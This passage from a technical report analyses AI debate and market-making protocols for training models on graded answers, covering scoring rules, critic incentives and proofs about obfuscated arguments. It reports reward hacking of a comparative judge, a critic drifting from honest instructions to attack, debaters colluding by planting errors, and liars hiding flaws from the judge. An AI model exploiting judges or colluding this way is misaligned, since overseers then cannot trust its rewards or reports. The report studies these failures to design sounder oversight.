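Azar and Micali used scoring rules for something more ambitious, which was to buy correct answers to problems that the buyer could never check. Their expert, Merlin, has unlimited computing power and says whatever pays best. The buyer, Arthur, wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ ways of setting n true-or-false variables satisfy a certain logical formula. He can't count them, but he can test one. Merlin announces a count, which amounts to claiming that a fraction p of the settings work. Arthur picks a setting at random, writes down b = 1 if it satisfies the formula and b = 0 if it doesn't, and pays Merlin an amount that simplifies to

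2 − 2(b − p)².

The probability that b equals 1 is exactly the true fraction, so Merlin maximises his expected pay only by announcing the true count, which Arthur never verifies. In the same way, the education department could find out what share of 100,000 attendance records contain errors by asking an AI and checking a single record.

Azar and Micali prove that schemes of this kind, with any fixed number of rounds, solve exactly the problems in the counting hierarchy. That is probably far more than ordinary interactive proofs can solve in a fixed number of rounds. With polynomially many rounds, the schemes reach PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues obtained for debate. Chen, McCauley and Singh, in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, extend the model to several experts.

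In practice, the extra reward for precision is tiny. If 12% of the records contain errors, an AI that says 13% loses 0.0002 in expected reward. The actual reward is about 1.97 or 0.45, depending on which record the clerk randomly pulls. A perfectly rational Merlin would act on the 0.0002 difference, but in training, noise would mostly hide it, and a system would need a great many samples to learn it.

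The bigger difficulty is that a scoring rule needs an outcome the debaters can't influence. A randomly chosen record meets this requirement, but the judge's final rating doesn't, because Alice can say 0.9 and then spend the debate arguing for 0.9. If the judge agreed, she would earn full marks under the quadratic rule, whatever the plan was worth.

### Two outputs compared

Many people find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give either one a mark. In this design Alice and Bob each write a plan and defend it, the judge picks one, and the winner earns 1. The holiday debate between Alaska and Bali worked like this. The developer then recovers scores from many such verdicts, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a beats b is

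P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

Here s(a) and s(b) are the scores to be found. If the staggered comparison beats the survey in 75% of debates, its score is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If the survey beats a third plan in 60% of debates, its score is higher than the third plan's by log 1.5, or about 0.4. The formula then predicts that the staggered comparison will beat the third plan in about 82% of debates, which the department can check. The prediction would fail badly if the third plan usually beat the staggered comparison, because each plan would then usually beat the next in a circle, and no set of scores can fit that pattern.

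The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scale has no fixed zero, and adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Two terrible plans can produce the same verdicts as two excellent ones, and the winner gets a reward of 1 in both cases. A system could therefore keep winning debates at a steady rate even if everything it wrote was useless.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that when both answers are wrong, it is hard to know which verdict would teach the model something useful, and that researchers have not looked into this much. He expected the problem to be solvable, though perhaps only with a lot more human effort and computing power. The difficulty arises even in simple arithmetic. The product of 17 and 24 is 408. One debater guesses 407, and the other uses the right method but slips in one column and gets 418. The guess is closer, but a teacher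 would probably rather encourage the second debater.

Reference plans give the scores the fixed zero point they lack. The department could include "do nothing" as a plan, set its score to 0 by definition, and have every other plan debate it occasionally. A plan that beats doing nothing only 55% of the time gets a score of 0.2, no matter how many other plans it has beaten. The reference plans have to stay the same from one training run to the next, and somebody still has to decide what they are worth.

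Even with a zero point, the scores measure how reliably the judge can tell two plans apart, not how much better one of them is. If two plans are identical except that one costs £10 less, the cheaper plan might win 99% of debates, a gap of 4.6. A plan with a much better but hard-to-explain comparison group might win only 60%, a gap of 0.4. The gaps also grow when the debaters improve, because clearer arguments make verdicts more lopsided even if the plans stay the same.

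Some evidence suggests that comparison without criticism can make a judge easier to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed a judge two solutions to the same maths problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would stop the judge from falling for an incorrect one. Instead, the system learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge marked solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and neither side could criticise the other's solution, so it is weak evidence of how a real debate between the two would go.

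### One output and a critic

Alternatively, only Alice writes a plan. Bob criticises it, and the judge gives it a rating r between 0 and 1. Alice receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r. This design is convenient for training because each debate rates one plan on a scale with a real zero.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model to play both parts in this game on maths problems. One judge model assessed Alice's final answer eight times, and their r was the share of times it judged the answer correct. For graded answers, the judge would have to give a score instead.

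Bob's reward doesn't depend on the plan's true value. He gains 0.3 if he talks the judge down to 0.4 on a plan that deserves 0.7, and he gains the same 0.3 if he talks the judge down from 0.9 to 0.6 on a plan that deserves 0.6. He has no reason to prefer the second case, or to stop at 0.6 in it.

Critics in yes-or-no debates are also rewarded for talking a judge out of a correct answer, but a sensible judge can ignore objections to minor points because they leave the answer correct. When answers are graded, each fault should lower the score, and every real plan has faults. Bob can make only true objections and exaggerate how much they matter. Alice can't answer him by showing that the plan is right, because they are arguing about how many marks to take off.

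Asking Bob to be fair doesn't seem to be enough. In one version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, he was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he ended up behaving just like a critic instructed to attack. He had a habit of quibbling about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won him a vote or two but rarely a majority. Such quibbles matter little when the verdict is yes or no, but if the judge is giving marks, every point taken off for a quibble directly increases Bob's reward.

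Bob's criticism does harm when a plan loses more points than others because it is easier to attack, even though it is no worse. Lowering every plan's score by the same amount would do no harm. A plan that names its 40 schools and their starting dates gives Bob plenty to question, while a vague one gives him very little, so Alice may learn to write vague plans.

Rewarding Alice with r and Bob with 1 − r also has a reasonable defence. Suppose that Alice, by arguing well, can always keep the rating from falling below what the plan deserves, and that Bob can always keep it from rising above. Then if both argue as well as they can, the plan gets exactly the rating it deserves, even if each debater cares only about their own reward. This requires that Alice can reply, since otherwise Bob has the last word, and that the judge can recognise a good reply, which no reward formula can ensure.

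Developers who don't trust their judge that far could change the critic's reward. The open format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets the critic agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a verifier than an advocate. That option is only useful if the critic is rewarded for agreeing, and with a reward of 1 − r, a critic who endorses an excellent plan gets almost nothing.

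Audits are a stronger remedy. Experts work out the true value v of a sample of plans, and Bob's reward for each plan in the sample is 1 − (r − v)², so he does best when the judge's rating is right. The department would also have to stop rewarding him with 1 − r for the rest. If it audited one plan in ten without telling him which, and kept the 1 − r reward for the other nine, he would still do best by pushing every rating to zero. The rewards for audited plans would have to be 90 times larger to limit his understatement to 0.05. Rewarding him only for audited plans avoids this, but then he gets no feedback from nine debates out of ten.

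Kenton and colleagues ran something close to a full audit with the answer key. They held Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for giving the correct verdict himself, he learned to tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. So he had trouble persuading the judge even when he could identify the right answer, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. If that is typical, an audit corrects the critic's incentive but leaves much of the problem unsolved.

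The department could also pay Bob for improving the judge's estimate. The judge gives a rating r₀ before the critique and r₁ after it, and Bob earns

(r₀ − v)² − (r₁ − v)².

Lowering an undeserved 0.9 to the correct 0.6 now earns him 0.09, and lowering a correct 0.7 to 0.4 loses him 0.09. He can also earn points by praising a plan that the judge has underrated. Scoring him this way still requires v, or a better-informed rating in its place, such as the evaluator's final view in Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's information markets. Any substitute brings back the risk that the last speaker will mislead the evaluator.

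Audits and rewards for improvement have another drawback. The game is no longer constant-sum, so Alice and Bob, who are often copies of one model, may both benefit from working together. Alice could add an empty boast to a plan worth 0.6, so that the judge first rates it 0.9. Bob exposes the boast and the rating returns to 0.6. Alice has lost nothing, and Bob has earned 0.09 for correcting an error that she planted for him. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated games in which each player's reward can be anything from 0 to 1 and the rewards need not add up to a fixed total. It gives learning algorithms that bring play to an equilibrium, but an arrangement like the one with the boast could be an equilibrium too.

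### Market making

*AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger's June 2020 proposal, uses two models, only one of which tries to persuade the judge. The predictor predicts what the judge will think after hearing all the arguments. The adversary then produces an argument meant to leave the judge with a view as different as possible from that prediction. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again, and the two models continue until the predictions stop changing. The developer eventually discards the adversary and keeps the predictor.

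The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share pays $1 if a claim turns out to be true and currently costs 60 cents. A trader who can raise the claim's probability to 75% should buy shares before doing so, and one who can lower it to 30% should first bet against the claim. Either trader profits more by moving the probability further from the current price. In Hubinger's version, the adversary moves the probability by making arguments, and the claim is about what the judge will end up believing. Once the price stops moving, it should already reflect every argument the adversary could make.

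In the simplest version, the predictor estimates the probability that the judge will answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but it can predict a rating instead. Suppose it expects the judge to give the survey plan 70 out of 100. The adversary points out that families who sign up for free meals differ from other families, and the judge's rating drops to 45. The adversary's reward is the difference, 25, and the predictor's penalty is the square of that difference. The predictor now predicts 45. The adversary then points out that the questionnaire records family income, which lets the department correct for some of those differences, and the rating rises to 55. After enough practice on other plans, the predictor should predict about 55 before hearing any arguments.

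The adversary earns as much for raising a rating as for lowering it, unlike a critic whose reward is 1 − r. Because the penalty is quadratic, the predictor does best by predicting the mean of the judge's possible final ratings.

Hubinger proposes a more general method for handling questions without yes-or-no answers. His predictor assigns a probability to every text the judge might give as a final answer, which a language model can do naturally. Ratings are a simple special case, since "55" is one such text. A full distribution also gives the department more information than a single number. If the judge will end up at 20 or 90 depending on whether the attendance records exist, a prediction of 55 matches neither outcome. Hubinger expects this method to include persuasive arguments for every position, whereas a debate covers only the debaters' two positions.

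The main weakness is that the predictor learns the judge's opinion, mistakes included. If the judge would score a well-written but useless plan at 85 after hearing everything, the correct prediction is 85. Hubinger acknowledges that, as in debate, false arguments might convince people more than true ones. He hopes to reduce the risk by letting the adversary question the earlier version of itself that made an argument, so that it can earn a reward by exposing a lie it told before.

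Both models must also be myopic, which means they optimize only for the reward from the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. It could also mislead the judge first and correct the error later. Suppose a sound argument would move the judge from 70 to 40, earning the adversary 30. The adversary could instead mislead the judge up to 90 and then present the sound argument, earning 20 and then 50, provided the predictor didn't anticipate these moves. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever his information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano concluded that the liar's incentive to split up his information made the scheme unworkable. Hubinger thinks this kind of myopia should be fairly easy to check, because it only requires detecting whether a model plans over several steps at all.

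A reply to *AI safety via market making* raises a different objection, that the judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from whatever arguments have appeared. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, so a short debate can settle a question that depends on a huge number of smaller ones. If the value of the plan depends on attendance totals from all 40 schools, a debater can claim a total and leave the opponent to point out the one school where the figure is wrong. A judge in market making has no reason to believe the total until someone has gone through all the schools.

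Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with language models. One copy of a model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and another copy argued for whatever would shift that probability most. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. On five tests of factual, commonsense and moral questions, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points for the Qwen models. For the GPT models, it rose by 1 to 3 points on four tests and fell by 1 point on the fifth. Two of the five GPT models got worse on four of the five tests.

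These results show that arguments from a second copy can improve a model's first answer. They don't test the incentives, because there was no separate judge to predict and nobody trained the models on the payments. Every question was also a choice between two answers. Gho and colleagues note this, and suggest that the market maker could give a probability distribution on broader tasks. Those tasks would probably also need a stricter stopping rule, since a range of 0.2 would be 20 marks on a 100-mark scale.

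The table sets the five designs side by side.

| Design | Output | Incentive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated threshold questions | A narrow range for the value, 1/128 wide after seven verdicts | Win each yes-or-no debate, with early ones worth more | One early mistake can ruin the estimate |
| Rival numbers | The median if the closer number wins, the mean under a quadratic rule | Be close to a rating that arrives later | Debaters can influence the rating if it comes from the judge |
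| Two outputs compared | Relative scores from the Bradley–Terry formula | Beat the other output | No zero, so two bad outputs look like two good ones |
| One output and a critic | A rating r for one output | The author raises r and the critic lowers it | The critic gains as much from unfair attacks as from fair ones |
| Market making | A prediction of the judge's final rating | The predictor matches the judge's final view and the adversary tries to move it | The prediction includes the judge's mistakes |

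## What has been proved about debates over numbers

A payoff rule helps only if the debater with the better case can win under it. Since 2018, theorists have proved that this debater can win in several forms of debate, under precisely stated conditions. Almost all of the theorems cover yes-or-no questions, even when the debaters state probabilities along the way, so applying them to a plan worth 75 out of 100 takes extra work.

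### What a guarantee promises

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out what such a proof has to show. A human-judgment oracle, written O, stands in for asking a person one small question, such as whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice argues that the answer to some larger question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The protocol has completeness c and soundness s if two things hold:

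- When the true answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- When the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to s or less, whatever she does.

The number c must be above 1/2 and s below it. The gap can be small, because the department can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, the majority of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

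Under the definition, the honest debater should also need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a few answers from the oracle, ideally the same number however long the argument is. The debaters may consult the oracle too, but they do this by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a real person's time.

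### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The limit on the honest debater's computation addresses a problem in the original theory, where Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters could compute anything. With realistic debaters, a liar can build an argument that everybody knows is wrong somewhere, but where nobody can find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

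*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates obfuscation with an example from Beth Barnes. A very large number x is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly check that x is not prime, but finding its factors is so hard that encryption systems rely on the difficulty. Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. At least one of those claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring x. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten again, and the chance that his chosen range contains a factor shrinks with every round.

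Barnes also saw such arguments emerge in experiments. Alice could make one about the school-meals study by presenting an analysis of 1,000 steps. Bob may have good independent reasons to think the conclusion is wrong, but if he can't point to a faulty step, he looks like the one bluffing.

### Doubly-efficient debate, step by step

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. In the simplest version, which assumes that people's answers never vary, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have contracts in mind. A single misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but no expert can read every draft that a model produces in training.

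Real judgements do vary. If the department asks ten people whether a study is flawed, perhaps seven will say yes. The main theorem therefore treats each answer as random. Let M be a procedure of T steps, written in plain language, some of which ask for human judgement. Alice claims that M would output 1 with probability at least 2/3 if people really answered all of its questions. If she is wrong, the probability is at most 1/3. For each step in turn:

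1. Alice states an estimate p̂ of the probability that the step's result is 1, given the results so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number. The step's result is 1 if what remains is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise. One honest debater is enough to make this draw fair.
3. Bob either accepts the step or challenges it, which ends the debate.
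4. After a challenge, the judge collects many answers to that step's question. If the share of 1s is too far from p̂, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step is the verdict.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study, estimating that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob challenges the estimate, and Alice wins only if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

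The difficulty is deciding what counts as close enough. Alice could shade every estimate by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and over thousands of steps these errors might add up to a wrong verdict. The theorem therefore needs a Lipschitz condition, which is a limit on how fast errors can add up. For some number K and every alternative oracle O′,

|P(M outputs 1 with O) − P(M outputs 1 with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

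Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the final probability shifts by less than K percentage points if no question's answer shifts by more than one point. Under this condition, they prove completeness of 3/5 and soundness of 2/5. The judge has to notice errors proportional to 1/K, which takes a number of answers proportional to K². That number depends on the length T only through K.

The protocol helps only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and for a badly behaved procedure K can be as large as T. The constants in the proof are also so large that, taken literally, they would require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to one question even when K is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the judge's work grows but doesn't give a realistic estimate of the work a real experiment would take.

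### Writing a utility as a probability

Alice's probabilities are used only to reach a yes-or-no verdict. But the final quantity, the probability that M outputs 1, can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can encode a graded answer. This encoding is not in the 2023 paper, but it follows from the definitions.

If the plan has a utility U between 0 and 1, the department needs a procedure that outputs 1 with probability U. It can draw a mark m at random from 1 to 100 and ask a person whether the plan deserves at least m. Someone who would give the plan 75 says yes to 75 of the 100 possible questions, so the procedure outputs 1 with probability 0.75. If people disagree, the probability is their average mark divided by 100. The department can instead list the criteria for a good plan, draw one with probability equal to its weight, and ask whether the plan meets it. K is about 1 in both cases,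 however long the list of criteria.

Applied to this procedure, the theorem separates plans worth at least 2/3 from plans worth at most 1/3, but gives no guarantee for plans in between, such as one worth 0.5. For a finer distinction, the department can have M run the evaluation n times and output 1 if the share of 1s is above a cut-off. Telling a utility of 0.6 from 0.7, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 240 runs, and telling 0.6 from 0.65 takes about 1,000. The random error in the share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the gap between two values requires about four times as many runs.

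Halving the gap also quadruples the number of answers the judge needs after a challenge. That number is proportional to K². Near the cut-off, a small shift in every answer can change the verdict, and K grows in proportion to the square root of n. The debaters' work grows roughly as K² × T. Both factors quadruple when the gap halves, so the total goes up about sixteenfold.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where Alice invents the plan herself and argues for it. Their result then guarantees that her plan meets the threshold, but not that it is the best plan. The department could raise the threshold until Alice can no longer meet it, but each increase near the top requires distinguishing values that are closer together.

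### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step is a heavy requirement. For a large piece of software, it would mean documenting in advance why each part works, thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable objection. Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, again lets Alice split her claim into subclaims and expand only some of them. To deal with obfuscation, it has Bob put a probability on each subclaim instead of saying which one is false, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

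Suppose Alice claims that the attendance records are good enough for the study, and Bob gives this a probability of 0.5. A round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's 0.5 is too low, too high or about right. She says too low.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. Here there is one for each of three years of records, and the claim holds if at least two of them do.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Say he gives each year 0.9, independently.
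4. A computer draws answers from Bob's probabilities and combines them. At least two of the three years come out as good 97% of the time, which contradicts his earlier 0.5. Alice said that 0.5 was too low, so she earns 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47 on average, times a factor for the round, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is furthest off, and the next round is about that one.

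In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. If Bob had stayed consistent with his earlier claim and given each year 0.5, he would have lost nothing in step 4. But Alice could then have picked a year she knew was good and gained when a person checked the records. Later rounds are worth more than earlier ones, so an honest Alice always recovers what she lost before Bob was caught.

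Now suppose that Alice obfuscates. Exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does this again in the next round, he is off by 0.01, and she can't gain much from errors this small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer all of her own subclaims earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of levels and ρ is a measure of stability. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can't split a claim into many parts at once.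 The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but its construction uses the true answers at each step, so it doesn't provide a way to build him and training would have to find him.

Stability means that a conclusion does not flip when a few of its supporting claims are slightly wrong. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. If all ten are true, Bob can still say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The probability he gives for each subclaim is then off by only 0.1, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

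If all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one with a single hidden lie. It rejects both, so a lack of stability makes it reject some correct answers but doesn't make it accept false ones. The original preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, and the 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim separately.

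The result holds only on average over a collection of questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge gets any particular question right. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. Because Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes. Although the debate uses probabilities, the question being debated still has a yes-or-no answer.

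### Checking a sample of the subclaims

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim, but she also states an answer for each subclaim, and the answers have to add up to her conclusion. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case Alice loses. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can answer.

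Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 2/3 of the papers do, but no more than half actually do. Then she has wrongly counted at least 1/6 of all the papers as support. A paper drawn at random from the 2/3 she counted has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being one of these. Ten independent draws would catch her at least 94% of the time, whether there are 99 papers or 9,900.

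If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to change the result. Checking one of the 50 at random finds it 2% of the time, and only checking all 50 is certain to find it. Under the protocol, Alice loses for offering an argument like this, even if it is correct. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when the evidence depends on fuzzy human judgement, because nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that one paper could overturn.

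For other ways of combining subclaims, the relevant quantity is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is ρ. Drawing a subclaim in proportion to these weights gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. It is 4 for the 2/3 majority and 50 for the bare majority.

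Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaim is false. After d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers at each of five levels and ρ = 4, he has at least one chance in 1,024 per debate, so a few thousand debates would usually be enough to catch a false claim, even though the full tree has about 9.5 billion branches.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question separately and honesty is a dominant strategy, so an honest debater doesn't have to adapt to the opponent. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and an honest Bob has the same chance of catching a false claim however Alice hides it.

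Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split in an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ answers about human judgement to be right 95% of the time. The proof assumes that they can learn what people think only by asking. A protocol might do better if human judgement had some known structure, but nobody can directly inspect the process that produces a person's opinions.

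Sensitivity is a serious problem for thresholds, and graded answers involve many of them. Suppose a plan gets one point for each of 100 checks it passes, and the question is whether it deserves at least 70 points. The figures below follow from the definition of sensitivity.

| Checks Alice says the plan passes | False claims needed to hide a failing plan | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one draw finds a false claim |
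|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 80 | 11 | 7.3 | 14% |
| 75 | 6 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 71 | 2 | 35.5 | 3% |
| 70 | 1 | 70 | 1% |

The same kind of argument about the same plan is easy to check when the plan's value is far above the threshold and hard to check when it is close. This is a problem for finding a score through repeated threshold questions, because that method moves each new threshold closer to the plan's true value, where these protocols perform worst.

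### Why an average can be easier than a threshold

The threshold causes the difficulty, not the 100 checks. The sampling argument is much simpler if the department wants the mark itself. The derivation in this part is new to this report and uses only elementary probability.

Let the plan's value U be the average of n subscores s₁, …, sₙ. Alice states a number s′ᵢ for each subscore, and her numbers average U + e, so she overstates the plan's value by e. Draw one subscore at random, with equal chances. Her expected overstatement of it is

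E[s′ᵢ − sᵢ] = (1/n) Σ s′ᵢ − (1/n) Σ sᵢ = (U + e) − U = e.

So if the mean is overstated by e, a randomly drawn subscore is overstated by e on average, no matter how many subscores there are or how Alice has spread the exaggeration among them. If the criteria have unequal weights, the same holds when each is drawn with probability equal to its weight.

The expected overstatement also does not shrink with recursion. If each subscore is an average of further subscores, Alice has to state values for those that average to the number she has already given. A random draw from these values is again overstated by e on average. After five levels the expected overstatement is still e, whereas in the debate about published papers the chance of catching a lie had fallen to about one in a thousand.

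Obfuscation does much less damage here for the same reason. Alice can still hide one false subscore among 1,000 where Bob will never find it, but because the plan's value is the average of the subscores, this raises it by at most 0.001. If the question is instead whether the plan passes a threshold, an equally well-hidden lie can reverse the answer.

This suggests a reward. After the draw, a person works out the true value of the chosen subscore, and the department pays Alice

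(her claimed total) − (her overstatement of the drawn subscore).

If her plan is worth 0.65 and she claims 0.75, the expected deduction is 0.10, so her average reward is 0.65. Her average reward would be the same if she told the truth or claimed 0.50. Survey statisticians call this formula a difference estimator. On average, the reward equals the plan's value, which is about the best a training signal can do. But it gives her no reason to state the subscores accurately, so if the department wants to rely on them, it should add a reward based on a proper scoring rule.

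Alice must commit to all her numbers before the draw, and she must not be able to influence it. Bob isn't needed so far, since a random number generator could make the draw. He becomes useful for catching lies if he has some idea where the exaggerations are, because he can then pick a subscore overstated by more than e. But his picks would make the average deduction too large, so a random draw is better for setting the reward.

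*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes the idea of doing without an opponent further by studying protocols in which a single AI proves the result of a long computation that uses human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when corrupting a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result. They show that such a computation always has low sensitivity.

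#### Noise

A figure of 0.1 for the average overstatement is useful only if the department can detect an overstatement that size. Suppose that Alice has inflated one subscore in ten by a full point. If the judge is perfect, any discrepancy proves that she has misstated something, and checking 29 randomly drawn subscores has a 95% chance of finding one. Suppose instead that she has inflated every subscore by 0.1, and that the judge's own marks vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, so no single discrepancy proves anything. Distinguishing her from an honest debater with 5% error rates then takes about 100 draws, or about 400 if the overstatement is only 0.05. Using averages therefore avoids the penalty for depth, but detecting half the difference still takes four times as many samples.

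If the judge overrates every subscore by 0.1, however, Alice can overstate everything by 0.1 and no number of draws will show it.

#### Values that are not averages

The derivation also assumes that the value is an average. Suppose instead that a plan is only as good as its weakest part. Of its 40 subscores, 39 are 0.8 and one is 0.1, because the plan would publish the names of absent children. The plan is therefore worth 0.1. If Alice says that all 40 subscores are 0.8, she overstates the plan's value by 0.7, but the average overstatement per subscore is only 0.7/40, or less than 0.02. A check of one random subscore would miss the error 39 times out of 40.

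Suppose that changing the subscores by an average of one point can change the total by at most L points. If Alice overstates the total by e, her average error on a randomly drawn subscore must be at least e/L. L is 1 when the total is a plain average and 40 when it is the lowest of 40 subscores. If every level combines its parts in this way, the bound after d levels is e/Lᵈ, which again shrinks with depth when L is greater than 1.

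Defining quality as an average works for many criteria, and a developer may prefer it because an average is easy to check. But some requirements are absolute; a good questionnaire, for example, doesn't make up for publishing children's names. A sensible compromise would be to debate absolute requirements separately as yes-or-no questions and use averages for criteria that trade off against each other.

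### A model where the answers are numbers

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), an early theoretical paper, puts graded answers into the debate itself and allows any measure of how far an answer is from the truth. For the question of which restaurant to visit, the measure could be how dissatisfied the person would be there, which is close to regret in a graded benchmark. A debate design is ε-truth promoting if optimal debaters never lead the judge to adopt an answer with an error above ε.

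Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number f(w) between 0 and 1 that depends on the features of the world w, and the error of an answer a is the distance |f(w) − a|. Each debater states a number. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge ends with an estimate f̂, and the first debater earns

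|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two debaters' answers. The second debater earns the negative of this. This is a contest between rival numbers in which the judge's final belief serves as the rating.

If the question depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the optimal answer is exactly right. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum possible, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

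Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble. The first is unfair to one side. Suppose a plan works only if all 40 schools keep good records, and they do. The honest debater has to go through all 40, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. In the second kind, the outcome is unstable. If the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of features equal 1, the judge learns nothing until the debaters reveal the last feature, and the only optimal answer is an uninformative 1/2. With a different prior, the judge confidently changes sides after each argument. In the third kind, a debater can stall by raising problems that sound serious but can be explained. The honest debater has to spend a turn on each explanation, or several if it is complicated, until the judge runs out of patience.

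These failures suggest testing a debate by swapping the speaking order. When the order matters, the debater who argues second has an advantage of up to the full difference between the highest and lowest optimal answers, and the worst possible error is at least half that difference. If the swap changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Experimenters can run this test without knowing the right answer, which makes it particularly useful for essays and plans. A debate that passes may still be unreliable, though, because the judge can be wrong in the same way whoever speaks last.

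The results are better when the most important features matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by L/4, and so on, and that each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N arguments each, the error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. For L = 1, that is 1/8 after 9 arguments each and 1/32 after 25. A short debate therefore gives a roughly right number, and a longer one improves it. The yes-or-no theorems have no equivalent guarantee, because a yes-or-no answer can't be roughly right.

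The model also works well when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence for or against a hypothesis. Each one then moves the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. The order of speaking doesn't matter, there is a single optimal answer, and both debaters start with their strongest points. The judge can stop early once the debater who is behind can't catch up. The remaining error comes from evidence that neither debater had time to present.

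That remaining error can be large even for a plain average. Suppose a plan's value is the average quality of the records at 40 schools. Thirty-six schools score 1 and four score 0, so the value is 0.9. The judge expects 0.5 from any school she hasn't heard about, and each debater can reveal five features. One debater reveals five good schools. The other reveals the four bad ones and something irrelevant. The judge's estimate is (5 + 31 × 0.5)/40, or about 0.51, far below the true value of 0.9.

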